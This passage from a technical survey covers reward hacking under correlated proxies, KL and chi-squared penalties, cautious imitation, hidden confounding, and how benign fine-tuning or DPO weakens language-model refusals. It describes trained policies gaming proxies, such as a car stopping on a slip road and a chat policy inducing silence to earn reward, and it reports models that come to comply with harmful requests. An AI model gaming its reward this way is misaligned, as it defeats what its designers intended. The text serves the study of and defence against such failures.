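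*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), the final version of their paper on occupancy measures, turns this property into a guarantee about the true reward. The paper defines a correlated proxy as a reward whose correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the reference visits. The two rewards can differ by any amount on those it never visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference.

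Let $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference, and let $J$ and $\tilde J$ be a policy's average true and proxy reward per step, with discounting. Let $D$ be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. If $g$ is the learned policy's gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, then

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}\Big),\qquad g=\frac{\tilde J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\tilde\sigma}$$

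To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder with mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing from the reference to the learned policy can raise the remainder's mean by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)D}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

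The same inequality limits the proxy gain $g$ to $\sqrt D$, so a policy has a positive guarantee only if $g$ exceeds a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of this maximum. The fraction is 60% when the correlation $r$ is 0.8 and 87% when it is 0.5.

If a policy always takes the one-in-a-million action, $D$ is about a million and the subtracted term is 10. The proxy gain is 5, so the bound is 5 − 10 = −5, which is exactly the true loss.

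This suggests training on the proxy reward minus $\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt D$. Copying the reference gives a bound of zero, so the policy that maximises this objective can't have a lower true reward than the reference, though its true reward may be no higher. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. They also prove that no penalty based only on action distributions can give this guarantee.

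The guarantee covers average true reward, and it limits harm only if the proxy is positively correlated with the absence of harm. In the dosing example, recovery has a correlation of −1 with the absence of harm, because dose B has higher rates of both recovery and harm than dose A. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit harm when the policy is trained on recovery.

### Five simulated settings

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, three of them in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators described earlier.

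- In the traffic task, a few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. Trained on the proxy alone, an automated car stops on the slip road for good. Motorway traffic flows faster because nobody merges, and the cars behind it never arrive.
- In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
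- In the insulin task, as before, the proxy counts the cost of treatment instead of the patient's health.
- In the language task, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the truth.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. A sprinkler makes every tomato look watered, and the proxy rewards the robot for standing in it.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin. For each type of penalty, it shows the result at the strength that worked best.

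| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Language | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
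| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every proxy reward correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, yet optimising the proxy without a penalty did great damage in all five tasks. The chi-squared penalty on visits did better than the reference in all four tasks where the researchers used it. In the language task, penalties on actions and on visits are equivalent, because each response counts as a single action. A separate language model compared the trained models' answers with the reference's, and the chi-squared version won 52% to 54% of comparisons in each of the five runs. The KL version's median win rate was 51.5%, but one run won only 12% of comparisons.

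Finding the best penalty strengths again required the true reward, and a wrong choice can give much worse results. In the traffic environment, the best chi-squared penalty on visits scored −1.15, while one a quarter as strong scored −54.35, nearly as bad as using no penalty.

A very strong penalty wasn't always safe in practice, although the theorem implies that it should be. At the largest strength tested, $\tilde\sigma$, which is enough for any correlation, the median insulin policy had a true reward of −113.3, far below the reference's −72.6. The language model ended slightly below its reference, at 16.13. The theorem assumes a perfect optimiser and the exact value of $D$, but all the experiments except the language task estimated $D$ with the kind of neural network described earlier.

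### Planning for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the lower bound with the exact worst case. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy, and maximise the return under the one that is worst for the policy. Measured in standard deviations above the reference, that return is

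$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D-g^2}$$

The first term is the part of the true reward that follows the proxy. The second is the worst case for the rest of the true reward, given how the policy differs from the reference, but the changes that produced the proxy gain no longer count against the policy. If the policy visits anything that the reference never visits, the worst case is unlimited.

With $r=0.8$ and $D=1$, a policy with a proxy gain of 1 has a guaranteed improvement of 0.8, compared with 0.5 under the earlier bound. With a gain of 0.6, both formulas give zero. Rearranging them shows that both are positive exactly when $g>\sqrt{(1-r^2)D}$. The robust version therefore doesn't certify any additional policies, but it guarantees a larger improvement for those that qualify and changes how training ranks them.

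Liu and colleagues compared their method with the earlier one on the same five tasks. The true reward for insulin is again in thousands, but the traffic figures are not. The worst cases leave out visits to states and actions that the reference policy never reaches.

| Task | Reference, true | Earlier method, true | Robust method, true | Earlier method, worst case | Robust method, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
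| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Grid world | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

In the pandemic task, the robust method did better than the reference policy and the earlier method did worse. In traffic, language and the grid world, the robust method earned somewhat less true reward. Part of its worst-case advantage comes from training the neural network for longer. The original network had too few updates to detect unfamiliar states, so policies trained with it still visited some.

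However, every worst case in the table is negative, while the reference's worst case is zero. An exact optimiser would have found a policy with a worst case of at least zero, since it could have copied the reference. The trained policies may be good, but the theorem doesn't certify any of them.

The choice of $r$ caused more trouble. In theory, a lower $r$ only makes the method more cautious. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 on every task except language, and in 23 of the 36 cases the learned policy had a lower true reward than the reference. At 0.1, the most cautious setting, this happened in all four tasks. They chose the $r$ with the highest worst-case return, which doesn't require the true reward, and the resulting policy beat the reference every time.

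A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This rules out many implausible rewards, and the worst case among the rest became positive, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. But when Liu and colleagues evaluated the same policies with true-reward features that had been left out of training, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. So the guarantee depends on the designers knowing every feature that matters.

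### Learning from records alone

Both methods train online, running the learned policy throughout training. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the main difficulty in offline learning is instead gaps in the data, and they leave the combination of the two problems to future work.

The inequalities compare two policies and hold however they were trained, so they also apply to offline learning. But $D$, like any distance between two policies' visits, is harder to estimate from records. If the reference produced the records, limiting $D$ also limits the coverage coefficient $C_2^\pi$, so it would control errors from both thin data and a bad proxy. More records reduce only the errors from thin data. With $r=0.8$ and $D=3$, the subtracted term stays at 1.04 standard deviations however many records there are.

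Finite records offer some protection against heavy tails. If rewards exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, a million records have a 99% chance of containing no reward above 10,000. An algorithm that values only recorded outcomes can't pursue a reward of one million that it has never seen. A reward model that scores new outputs isn't limited to rewards in the records. Pessimism can also help, as it did when Li and colleagues trained offline policies on deliberately wrong rewards.

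The correlation $r$ is the hardest quantity to estimate, because it requires the true reward for a sample of states and actions. Liu and colleagues suggest having people label such a sample and using the lower end of a confidence interval for $r$. If 100 labelled pairs show a correlation of 0.8, the lower end is about 0.72, and the proxy gain a policy needs rises from 60% to 70% of the maximum. But a sample from the reference policy's behaviour is likely to miss rare errors. Even a sample of 10,000 pairs would omit the one-in-a-million action 99% of the time. The estimated correlation would then be 1 and the penalty zero, so the learned policy would be free to take that action every time.

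## When the safe policy is known only through a copy or a record

The penalties and limits described so far measure distance from a reference policy whose action probabilities the designers can calculate. In a hospital, the safe policy is whatever the doctors do, so the designers usually can't calculate its probabilities. They instead fit a model to the doctors' recorded decisions and use it as the reference. But the doctors may have relied on signs that the records omit, and the ward may have changed since the decisions were recorded. A learned policy can therefore stay close to the reference during training and still be far from the safe policy.

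### Close to the copy, far from the original

Suppose the doctors never give dose C, but the fitted model gives it with probability one in 1,000. Imitation training usually minimises the KL from the doctors to the model, which here is only 0.001 nats, so the copy looks almost perfect. But a limit of 5 nats from the copy allows the learned policy to give C to about 80% of patients, and the KL from the learned policy to the doctors' policy is then infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove that this KL can be infinite even when the KLs from the doctors to the copy and from the learned policy to the copy are both arbitrarily small.

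More records would help, but slowly. After a million decisions without dose C, a simple Bayesian estimate would still give that dose a probability of about one in a million, and a learned policy allowed a KL divergence of 5 nats from the estimate could raise the probability to 41%.

The main theorem concerns situations that have never arisen. The copy is an ideal Bayesian imitator, which takes a weighted average of the predictions of every computable rule that might describe the doctors' behavior. A rule's weight depends on how well it predicted the records and on its length as a computer program, and each extra bit halves the weight.

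Take any rule that fits the records. A second rule could agree with it until some new event, such as the first admission dated 2030, and from then on take whatever actions maximise the training reward. Both rules fit the old records equally well, so no amount of old data favours the first over the second. If the second rule's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the first one's weight. The learned policy can therefore switch to reward-maximising behaviour after the event at a cost of at most

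$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{copy})\le\Delta\ln 2$$

For 100 extra bits, this is about 69 nats in total, however many decisions follow. More records make the remaining new events more complicated to describe, which raises $\Delta$. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining new event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The ideal imitator is impossible to build, and the theorem shows only that such a policy exists, so they also tested a real language model in the experiment on empty replies described earlier. Mixtral, an open model trained to predict text, was the reference and also generated a student's side of a conversation. The learned policy generated the teacher's side and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

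With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, the policy used much of it in the first few turns to establish mutual silence. Continuing the silence then used very little of the budget, because Mixtral predicts that a silent conversation will stay silent. The 10-nat policy did the same less successfully. A judge model, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose the original Mixtral over the 10-nat policy in 84.7% of comparisons and over the 20-nat policy in 88.7%.

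A divergence of 10 nats is enough to turn an event with a probability of one in 22,000 into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a human teacher would repeatedly respond to a student with silence in even one conversation in 22,000. If they are right, the policy was more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the copy. The experiment supports the idea that a small divergence from an imitator is enough for an optimiser to produce simple behaviour that people would avoid. It doesn't show that this behaviour would be catastrophic, and it rests on six training runs.

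### A copy that asks for help

They propose using a more cautious copy, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It ranks candidate models of the doctors by weight, which is each model's probability given the records. It shortlists a model if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and every model ranked above it. The copy then gives each action the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives it, and defers to a doctor with the leftover probability.

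Suppose two models remain. One gives dose A to 90% of patients and B to 10%. The other gives A to 85%, B to 10% and C to 5%. The cautious copy gives A with probability 85% and B with probability 10%, never gives C, and refers the remaining 5% of cases to a doctor.

If the true policy is among the candidates and starts with weight $w$, it stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. While it does, the copy never overstates the probability of an action. Lower probabilities in the reference can only increase the KL, so

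$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{cautious copy})\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A limit of 5 nats from the cautious copy is therefore at least as strict as a limit of 5 nats from the doctors. If the doctors never give C, a policy within the limit never gives it either.

The price is that the learned policy sometimes has no acceptable action and must hand the decision to a person. If $\theta_t$ is the probability that the copy asks at step $t$, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

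$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\le|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

The copy must eventually ask less and less often, but the bound on how much it asks is enormous. With 25 actions, $w=0.001$ and a 1% chance that the shortlist drops the true policy, the bound is about $6\times10^{20}$, large enough to let the copy ask at every decision any hospital will ever make. A second bound limits the probability of a bad event that would be unlikely under the demonstrator. With the same numbers, even at the first step, this bound is below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about $e^{-8{,}400{,}000}$.

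The copy did much better in a toy simulation, where it chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million candidate models. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it never lost a client and asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or in about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps that called for a recommendation. The true policy was among the candidates, which is hard to arrange when copying real doctors. Nobody yet has a practical version for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating the shortlist with several separately trained models, but they hesitate to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible.

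### Estimating the baseline from counts

Baseline bootstrapping, which copies the reference wherever records are scarce, can also work with an estimated reference. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate each action's probability by its share of the records in that state. They prove that the learned policy still improves on the true baseline, up to a larger margin:

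$$\hat\zeta=\zeta+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|+4\ln(1/\delta')}{2N}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, $N$ is the number of recorded trajectories, and the failure probability rises from $\delta$ to $\delta+2\delta'$. A guarantee on return is possible because return is an average, so small errors in the visits cause small errors in the return. Small errors can change the KL much more, since a single action that the doctors never take can make it infinite.

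The extra margin depends on the number of stays, so a few very long ones can't replace many short ones. With 750 states, 25 treatments and 20,000 stays, the margin is about 2.4 times the largest possible return. This is more than the gap between the best and worst returns, so any policy would satisfy the guarantee. The proof also treats the estimated baseline as if it had produced the records, although the baseline is calculated from them.

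Simão and colleagues tested the method on the simulated helicopter, using 1,000 datasets of each size. The true baseline scores 2.27. In the table, the copy is a neural network trained to predict the recorded actions.

| Policy | Mean, 3,000 steps | Runs above the baseline | Mean, 10,000 steps | Runs above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copy alone | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3.2% |
| Strict bootstrapping, true baseline | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
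| Strict bootstrapping, copy | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft bootstrapping, true baseline | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100% |
| Soft bootstrapping, copy | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |

With 10,000 steps, using the copy reduced performance only slightly. With 3,000, soft bootstrapping still beat the baseline on average, but about a quarter of the policies did worse than the true baseline. The copy by itself nearly always did worse, even though it was meant only to reproduce the baseline.

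### Small copying errors over a long stay

A copy does worse than its original partly because its mistakes take it to unfamiliar states. Suppose it chooses the wrong action in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the doctors visit. Over $T$ decisions, the chance of at least one mistake can reach $T\varepsilon$, and the first mistake can make up to $T$ decisions wrong. Ross and Bagnell's 2010 bound on the number of mistakes is therefore $T^2\varepsilon$. With 20 decisions per stay and a 1% error rate, the bound is 4 mistakes per stay, compared with 0.2 if mistakes didn't affect later decisions.

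Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the length of the task need not matter so much. They train the copy to maximise the probability of the recorded actions and assume that the true policy is among the candidates. The argument is simplest if the doctors always choose the same action in the same state. A candidate that differs from the doctors in a fraction $e$ of stays matches $n$ recorded stays with probability at most $(1-e)^n$. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 recorded stays, we can be 95% confident that every candidate that fits the records differs from the doctors in fewer than 0.1% of stays. The bound is the same whether a stay has 20 decisions or 2,000.

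The probability of a harm can then rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. That is a small increase for common harms, but a catastrophe that happens to one patient in a million under the doctors could become about 1,000 times as likely.

The argument requires the copy to match the doctors' actions exactly. When actions are continuous, such as the flow rate of a drip, a copy can be extremely close to the doctors' rate in every state without ever matching it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these tiny errors can grow exponentially, even in systems where disturbances normally die out.

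Their proof uses two systems that look identical in the expert's records. The expert corrects any deviation in a certain direction, but it never deviates in that direction, so the records contain no corrections. Let $a$ be the strength of the learned policy's response to such a deviation. For one choice of their constants, if the policy matches the expert on the recorded states, each step multiplies a deviation by the following factors:

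| | Factor per step | Values of $a$ for which deviations die out |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | $1.4+a$ | −2.4 to −0.4 |
| System 2 | $a-0.9$ | −0.1 to 1.9 |

No value of $a$ works in both systems. The best compromise, $a=-0.25$, makes deviations grow by 15% per step in either one, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

In their general theorem, the expert never incurs any cost. Yet for every algorithm that learns only from the expert's data, there is a problem in which the learned policy's cost grows as $1.05^H$ over $H$ steps with some fixed probability, up to a ceiling. Over 200 steps, that multiplies the initial error by about 17,000. The theorem covers offline reinforcement learning as well as imitation, even when the algorithm knows the cost function. It applies to smooth policies that respond only to the current state and whose randomness is the same in every state. If the system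 is unstable when left alone, errors can double at every step, whatever the algorithm or policy.

Doing nothing would be stable in both systems in the table, so the designers have a policy that keeps deviations small. Copying the expert's recorded actions loses that protection. In simulations of a similar system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that the learned policies performed worse in use as training continued, while their error on held-out records fell. Even random actions did better over time than the learned policies.

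*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common practices in robotics can prevent the exponential growth. If the system is stable on its own, the policy can choose several actions at a time and carry them out without reacting to the state in between, which gives deviations time to fade. Otherwise, the designers can add noise to the expert's actions during data collection, so that the records show how the expert recovers. The second practice requires new data, and on a ward it would mean deliberately giving patients slightly wrong doses.

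### What the doctors saw and the records omit

Even an exact copy of the recorded behaviour can be unsafe if doctors used information that nobody recorded. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are frail, which doctors can see at the bedside but the records don't show. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the robust patients and 10% of the frail ones. Among robust patients, 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it. Among frail patients, 30% recover with the drug and 50% without it, and the drug causes serious bleeding in 20%. Nobody else bleeds.

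In the records, 420 of the 500 treated patients recovered and 10 bled, while 265 of the 500 untreated patients recovered. The drug therefore appears to raise recovery from 53% to 84%, with a 2% risk of bleeding.

| Policy | Recovery estimated from records | True recovery | Bleeding estimated from records | True bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 68.5% | 68.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Drug for a random half | 68.5% | 62.5% | 1% | 5% |
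| Drug for everyone | 84% | 60% | 2% | 10% |
| Drug for nobody | 53% | 65% | 0% | 0% |

An algorithm that maximises recovery with a 2% limit on harm gives everyone the drug, which lowers recovery and causes ten times the doctors' rate of bleeding. A perfect copy, with zero KL divergence from the recorded probabilities, gives the drug to a random half of these patients, because half received it in the records. This causes five times the doctors' rate of bleeding. More records would not change these estimates. If the doctors had never treated frail patients, the records would contain no bleeding, but a support constraint would still allow the drug for everyone.

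The best policy that uses only the recorded information gives the drug to nobody. Its recovery rate is 65%, below the doctors' 68.5%, so no algorithm restricted to this information could match them.

Hidden differences between patients have misled medicine on a large scale. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, give the example of hormone therapy after menopause. In an observational study, women who took it had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. A parallel randomised trial stopped its hormone therapy arm early because heart disease was dangerously common among the women in it.

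Kallus and Zhou address this problem by assuming a limit on the strength of the hidden influence. Their parameter $\Gamma$ is the largest factor by which hidden information can multiply or divide a patient's odds of receiving a treatment. In the example, the recorded odds of getting the drug are 1 to 1, while the true odds are 9 to 1 for robust patients and 1 to 9 for frail ones, so the correct $\Gamma$ is 9. They then choose the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline across all hidden influences within that limit. If $\Gamma$ is large enough, the policy is no worse than the baseline, up to a sampling error that shrinks with more records.

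Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive the tightest possible bounds for a single policy under this assumption. Doctors treated half of the 1,000 patients, so each treated patient stands for 2 patients on average, but with $\Gamma=9$ may stand for between 1.11 and 10. In the worst case, every treated patient who recovered stands for only 1.11, so if everyone got the drug, recovery could be as low as $420\times1.11/1{,}000=47\%$. Kallus and Zhou's looser calculation gives 37%. If nobody got the drug, the tight bounds put recovery between 29% and 74%, so they can't show that treating everyone is better than treating nobody. Kallus and Zhou's method would therefore keep a baseline of treating nobody. Hess and colleagues' main method instead picks the policy with the best worst case, so it would give everyone the drug,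 since 47% is higher than 29%.

What the bounds show depends heavily on $\Gamma$, which can't be determined from the records. With $\Gamma=2$, the tight bounds put recovery at 76% or more if everyone gets the drug and 65% or less if nobody does. They would then certify that treating everyone raises recovery by at least 11 percentage points, when it actually lowers recovery by 5. Kallus and Zhou suggest choosing $\Gamma$ by asking whether an unrecorded factor could affect treatment as much as a recorded one, such as age.

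Hess and colleagues compared the methods on simulated patients, giving the robust ones the correct $\Gamma$. When $\Gamma$ was 2, a standard method improved on random treatment by 1.31, Kallus and Zhou's method by 1.21 and their own by 1.12. When $\Gamma$ was 6, the improvements were 0.09, 0.40 and 0.89. Protection against hidden influences therefore reduced the improvement slightly when they were weak and increased it greatly when they were strong.

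Hess and colleagues' bound compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case, even though the two cases may require different hidden influences. In the example with $\Gamma=9$, the bound would allow a loss of 44 percentage points when a policy that treats nobody replaces an identical one. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) evaluates both policies under the same hidden influence, so the difference between identical policies is always zero.

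All three methods handle a single treatment decision and protect the average outcome, so they would need a separate bound on bleeding. Kallus and Zhou's guarantee also requires every kind of patient to have some chance of each treatment, including kinds that the record doesn't distinguish. Doctors who never give a frail patient the drug violate this assumption, and careful doctors are more likely to do so.

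### When the ward changes

Most of these guarantees also assume that the learned policy will face the same conditions that produced the records. Patients must arrive with the same mix of illnesses, and a given treatment must have the same effects. The density ratio between two policies is so simple only because the factors for admission and physiology cancel. If conditions change, they no longer do:

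$$\frac{p^{\text{new}}_\pi(\tau)}{p^{\text{old}}_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}=\frac{d_0^{\text{new}}(s_0)}{d_0^{\text{old}}(s_0)}\;\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\;\prod_t\frac{T^{\text{new}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{T^{\text{old}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}$$

Suppose the policies' part of this ratio is at most 100. If some kinds of patient become 1.5 times as common, and each of 20 transitions can become 1.05 times as likely, the whole ratio is at most about 400. If a new supplier's drug is twice as concentrated, a familiar dose may have effects that were impossible before, which can make the ratio infinite. This invalidates the proof that a policy within the support of a harmless reference is also harmless, even if the learned policy copies the reference exactly.

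Pessimism and worst-case planning don't solve this, because their margins cover errors from limited data. As records from the old ward accumulate, the margins shrink around the old ward's conditions. Doctors may notice that the new drug is stronger and give less of it, while a policy trained on the old records keeps giving the old dose. A guarantee that the policy does at least as well as the doctors on the old ward doesn't extend to the new one.

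Introducing the learned policy can itself change the conditions. Kallus and Zhou assume that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, an assumption that fails if the policy gives a scarce drug to everyone and the ward runs out. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's bound on bad events assumes that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it, which isn't true if nurses question a doctor's unusual prescription but carry out a computer's without checking.

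The cautious copy can handle new situations because it keeps learning from the demonstrator. When the shortlisted models give different predictions for an unfamiliar patient, the copy queries a doctor and adds the answer to its data. An offline policy can't do this because it learns only from old records.

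## Language models fine-tuned from a safe model

For a language model, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the reference is an aligned model, which its developers have trained to refuse harmful requests. The developers avoid two of the hospital's difficulties. They can calculate the reference's probabilities exactly because they have the model, and the policy's choices fully determine the text, with no unknown physiology involved. Even so, fine-tuning (further training) often makes the model less safe.

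Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation are offline methods because they learn from fixed data. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example answers, while preference optimisation uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates new responses throughout training and a reward function scores them, so designers can see what the current policy does on the training prompts.

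### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two aligned models on ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a standard data set of this kind, the share of responses with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. A second data set, Dolly, had a similar but smaller effect.

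The supervised fine-tuning objective has no term that keeps the model near the reference. It only makes the example answers more likely, and these data sets contain hardly any harmful requests. How the model responds to such requests after training therefore depends on how it generalises from harmless ones.

Adding examples of refusals to the data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21.8% with 250 of them mixed into Alpaca and 22.1% with 1,000, both about four times the original 5.5%.

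Newer models have the same weakness, although it depends on the fine-tuning data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless data sets. In 84 of them, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The researchers fine-tuned seven of the models with the same light method, three times on each data set. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, while school maths problems did so in only one of the seven models. One version of Ministral-8B complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, up from 24.3% before fine-tuning. Runs with the same model and data but different random seeds could differ by up to 26 points.

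*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples could raise the success rate of harmful requests from near zero to as much as 85.7%. The damage was comparable whether the examples were those whose training updates conflicted most with safety, those that conflicted least, or a random selection. Removing the few highly conflicting examples that earlier researchers had blamed would therefore not solve the problem. The choice of examples can still matter. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), which studied models that take speech as input, fine-tuning on harmless recordings chosen by a measure of proximity raised the success rate of attacks from single digits to as much as 87.12%.

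### The model still recognises harmful requests

Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning erases a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or only changes how the model uses that ability. For each aligned model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using activations at the last word of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including those that complied with most harmful requests.

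The difference appeared a few tokens later, just before the answer began. There, the gap between the two kinds of request shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The gap was smaller in models whose compliance had risen more. This correlation does not prove a mechanism, because a probe shows what information the activations contain, which may differ from what the model uses.

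Guo and colleagues found some causal evidence that the fault lies near the output. When they copied internal activations between a safe model and its fine-tuned version, the final layer most influenced whether the model refused. They also found that a few safety examples could restore refusals, and that starting the answer with a fixed refusal-like phrase could halve the success rate of harmful requests without any training.

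Safety lost in this way may therefore be easy to repair, but designers first have to notice the loss, and ordinary tests of usefulness are poor at detecting it. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10% while refusals collapsed.

### Preference pairs leave probability unaccounted for

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, has the reference in its formula, so it might seem better at keeping the model close. Rafailov and co-authors introduced it in 2023 as a shortcut to the best policy under a KL penalty. As in the earlier sections, that policy is the reference reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

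$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The term $c(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt. The method assumes that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. In the difference, $c(x)$ cancels, and training can maximise the probability of the recorded preferences directly:

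$$\max_\pi\sum\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

This needs no separate reward model and no new responses. But the formula depends only on the relative probabilities of the responses in the recorded pairs.

In the dosing example, the reference gives dose A to 90% of patients, B to 10% and C to nobody, so every recorded pair compares A with B. Suppose a policy fits the preferences best when it gives A three times as often as B. A policy that gives A to 75% of patients and B to 25% does this, with a KL of 0.09 nats from the reference. A policy that gives A to 7.5%, B to 2.5% and the toxic dose C to 90% has the same ratio of A to B and therefore the same DPO score, but its KL from the reference is infinite.

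Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that the problem remains even if the rewards implied by the DPO policy match the true rewards, up to a small average error on the reference's responses. This is more than DPO can learn from preferences, which reveal only differences between rewards. In the paper's example, the reference can produce only two of three responses. If the policy slightly underestimates the rewards of both, their probabilities add up to less than one, and the third response gets the rest. With $\beta=0.1$ and an underestimate of 0.05 on a reward scale of 0 to 1, the third response gets a probability of $1-e^{-0.5}$, or 39%.

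A real language model gives every response some positive probability, so the KL is always finite, but it can still be very large. For example, moving half of the probability to responses that the reference gives with probability $e^{-100}$ produces a KL of about 49 nats. Song and colleagues' example shows only that the DPO objective doesn't exclude the bad policy, not that training will choose it. Where the missing probability goes depends on how the network generalises.

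Online training closes this gap by calculating the KL on responses sampled from the model as it trains. If the model starts to give dose C, C appears in the samples and the penalty rises. Copying the reference has no penalty, so the best policy's KL can't exceed the range of the learned reward divided by $\beta$. With a range of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 10 nats.

A KL limit still allows very large density ratios, so the guarantee that Song and colleagues prove for online training assumes that these ratios are reasonably small for every policy within the limit. DPO needs them to be small for every policy, including those outside the limit.

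They also propose a compromise, HyPO, which learns preferences from the fixed pairs but calculates the KL on fresh, unlabelled responses. In summarising online posts, models trained with HyPO produced better summaries than those trained with DPO and stayed closer to the reference.

### Training on refusals that reduces refusals

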